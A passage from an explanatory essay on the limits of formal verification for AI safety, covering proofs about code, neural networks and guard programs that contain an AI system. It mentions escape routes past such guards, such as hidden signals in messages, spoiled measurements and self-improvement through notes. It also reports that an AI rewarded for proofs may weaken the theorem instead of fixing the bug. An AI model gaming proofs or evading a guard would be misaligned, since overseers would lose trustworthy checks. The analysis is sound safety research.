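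People still have to trust the models of the processor and of Linux, which Keles considers a huge amount to trust. Anthropic's model covers a single-threaded program that has all its code in one file and stays within a fixed memory budget. OpenNET lists threads, code loaded at run time and misbehaving hardware among the risks outside the proof. The proof therefore does not rule out a row-hammer attack, which flips bits in neighbouring memory.

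The model uses a RISC-V processor, but far more computers in use have x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to describe. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof that covers a complete Linux process on x86.

In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google went beyond crashes and used AI agents to prove security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol, on its unmodified machine code. One property is forward secrecy, which means somebody who steals the current keys still can't read earlier messages. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while other agents searched for proofs on their own. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model. They cover a test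 program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). The 26,000 lines have to be trusted, because a proof checker can't establish whether they are right. They make up only 0.4% of the total, but are about three times as many lines as seL4's C code.

### The physical and social world

Dickson's critique came two years before these projects, but they do not refute its main point. Computers are unusual because people built them to follow exact rules. Dickson argued that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, it would be very hard to measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove what an AI will do in the real world.

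Safety is probably hardest to prove in biology. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that proposals of this kind would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't know what much of human RNA does, and a full model would also need quantum chemistry. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted DNA synthesisers to require a proof of safety. A synthesiser could compare an order with a list of known viruses, but proving a new sequence harmless would take knowledge that biologists don't yet have.

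A commenter on Dickson's post, evidently Omohundro, replied that people don't have to verify whatever systems exist, because they can design systems so that a proof is possible. Like Kang and Kim's point about particular programs, this answers the objection that no procedure can verify every program. It also applies to Young's result, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, that even simplified forms of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, but designers can choose easier cases.

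The reply is convincing where designers can prevent all the harm by limiting some quantity. The proof for the chess arm needed a maximum speed for the visitor's hand, but no information about its muscles or the visitor's intentions. There is no such quantity for a virus or a conversation. If the robot talks its operator into a bad decision, the harm depends on what the words mean to that person, and limiting the number of words would hardly help. Another commenter, who strongly supported proof-carrying code, still found the proposals Dickson was criticising "wildly unrealistic".

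### Proving the wrong thing

As proofs become easier to produce, mistakes in what people choose to prove matter more. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus, who write for a company that sells verification, point out that no checker can determine whether the formal model matches the real program or whether the theorem expresses what people want.

AI can write a formal model that passes every check but doesn't match the software it is supposed to describe. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that uses an algorithm called Raft to keep its copies in sync. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Leading AI models scored close to 100% on syntax in that test but only about 46% on agreement with the actual code.

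A second example shows how a false claim can become a theorem. Researchers gave an AI translator the deliberately false statement that if $3^x=5$, then $3^{x+2}=51$. (The correct value is 45, because $3^{x+2}=9\cdot 3^x$.) The translator's Lean version added the assumption that $x$ is a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x=5$, so the Lean version is true whatever value it gives for $3^{x+2}$.

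A proof about the chess robot's energy gatekeeper could be equally useless. If the gatekeeper stores its recorded total in 8 bits, "the recorded total never exceeds 255" is a valid theorem however much energy the robot takes. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an AI rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the theorem instead of finding the bug. A second AI is an unreliable reviewer, since AI judges missed a quarter of the failures in a study of specifications that language models had written for Verus.

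There is no agreement on what a correct specification of harm would be. Keles compares software to a car. Engineers can state what the engine should do, but no formula captures a good seat because it depends on users' wishes and taste. Harm to people is more like the seat in this respect. Young goes further and argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not just practical.

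Defenders of proof accept much of this and want people to control the specification. Chaudhuri and colleagues' system accepted only proofs of an approved specification. Anthropic avoided the dispute by choosing a property that hardly anyone would contest, that a library should not crash on a malformed file. Tolmach and Klaus recommend deriving the model from the program by fixed rules, or at least running both on the same inputs and comparing the results.

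Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. To check whether Claude's interpreter behaved like CPython itself, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs through both. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 mismatches were known edge cases. Nobody can test a definition of harm this way, because there is no equivalent of CPython to supply the right answers.

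Keles therefore wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". A limited AI system could accurately be described as "proved to stay within 100 units of metered energy", but calling it "proved safe" would suggest far more than anyone had shown.

### What people can prove about neural networks

Most of the software in these projects follows rules a programmer wrote. A neural network's behaviour comes instead from a very large number of learned weights, and the theorems about networks are much weaker.

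Suppose a network watches for hands near the chess arm. For a camera image $x$ it calculates a score $s(x)$, positive for "hand" and negative for "no hand". One thing people can prove is a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how quickly the score can change as the image changes:

$$|s(x')-s(x)|\le L\,\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

If the score for a test image is 4 and $L$ is 20, every image closer to it than $4/20=0.2$ also gets a positive score. This property, called local robustness, would protect against a speck of dust or a small, carefully chosen change. But the theorem starts from an image people have already labelled, and it doesn't cover a gloved hand that looks unlike any test image. The proof for the chess arm depended on the sensor's overall miss rate, which still has to be measured by testing.

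*Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, an unsigned overview, puts the limit for such proofs at about a million neurons, and only in specialised cases. Size matters because a common type of artificial neuron has two modes, giving either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs, so 300 neurons can have up to $2^{300}$ combinations of modes (about $2\times10^{90}$). Verifiers save time by using looser bounds that cover many combinations at once, but a bound that is too loose proves nothing useful. For a language model, defining the property to be proved is an even bigger obstacle than size, because nobody knows how to write "does not deceive its owner" as a bound on the network's output.

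One reply is to extract what the network has learned and verify that instead, as Tegmark and Omohundro proposed. The speaker in *Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, described a network that had learned to add. An automated method extracted a Python program that did the same thing, and the researchers then proved in Dafny that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including numbers that weren't in the training data. The speaker called this a toy example. Addition has a short exact method, and there may be no comparably short program for recognising a hand. The proof covers only the extracted program, so people have to run that program in place of the network.

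The other reply is to prove something about the barrier around the network instead of the network itself. The emergency stop on the chess arm works this way, as did the gatekeeper in ARIA's original plan. Such a barrier can be small enough to verify with today's methods, however large the network is.

### When conditions change

A theorem about a machine stays true, but it no longer applies if the machine stops meeting its assumptions. The chess arm was safe because it stopped within 0.1 seconds, and in that time the arm and a hand could together cover 0.25 metres. If the brake wears until stopping takes 0.15 seconds, they can cover 0.375 metres, and the arm can hit a hand that the sensor detected 0.25 metres away.

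Proofs about compiled code apply only to the exact file they cover, and a new version of the library or even of the compiler can produce a different file. Redoing the proofs would have been a serious burden in 2009, when changing less than 5% of seL4 took about a person-year of new proof work. For software, easily produced proofs are a good answer to this problem, since an AI that can handle 239 programs in a few weeks could probably repeat most of the work for each release. A computer can also easily check whether a file has changed and block it from running without a new proof.

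A brake can wear down without any warning that the proof's assumptions no longer hold. Defenders of the provable-safety plans would monitor the assumptions and switch to a backup when one fails. For example, the robot arm could measure its stopping time every morning and stay switched off for play if it exceeds 0.1 seconds. This works only for changes that the designers expected and can measure, and only if the robot has no motive to spoil the measurement.

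### Omohundro's first limits today

None of the proofs by Claude or AlphaProof Code limits an AI system, so applying them to Omohundro's four early limits takes some inference. A modern AI system runs on many processors with much supporting software, far beyond what a formal model of one single-threaded program covers. The realistic target is a small guard program on its own simple computer, with the AI's power, network connection and updates passing through it. The table shows what people could probably prove about such a guard now.

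| Limit | Within reach of a proof | Outside the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Run only on specified hardware | The guard forwards only permitted messages | Hidden signals, or a person who copies the system |
| Use only specified resources | The guard never grants more than the budget | Power that bypasses the meter |
| Shut down in specified conditions | The guard cuts the power when a reading leaves its range | False readings, or harm from stopping |
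| Limit self-improvement | The guard installs only updates that come with an accepted proof | Improvement without any update |

The resource limit is the easiest to guarantee, at least for computing time and memory, which the guard can count exactly. The limit on hardware can be guaranteed nearly as well for ordinary network traffic, but permitted messages could carry a hidden code, so designers would have to keep them few and simple. Reliable shutdown could be proved for a chess program but not for the robot on the stairs, because that proof would need a physical model showing that some sequence of movements always ends safely.

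Self-improvement is the hardest of the four to limit. The guard can keep the robot's program and network weights unchanged, but the robot could still write better openings in its notes, or store instructions in a data file and follow them, as Omohundro had feared in Memphis. To rule out self-improvement and nothing else, designers would need a formal measure of the robot's capability, which nobody has. They could instead prove something stricter, that the guard erases all the robot's notes after each game. This would stop the robot from improving between games, but would also prevent it from learning from any of them.
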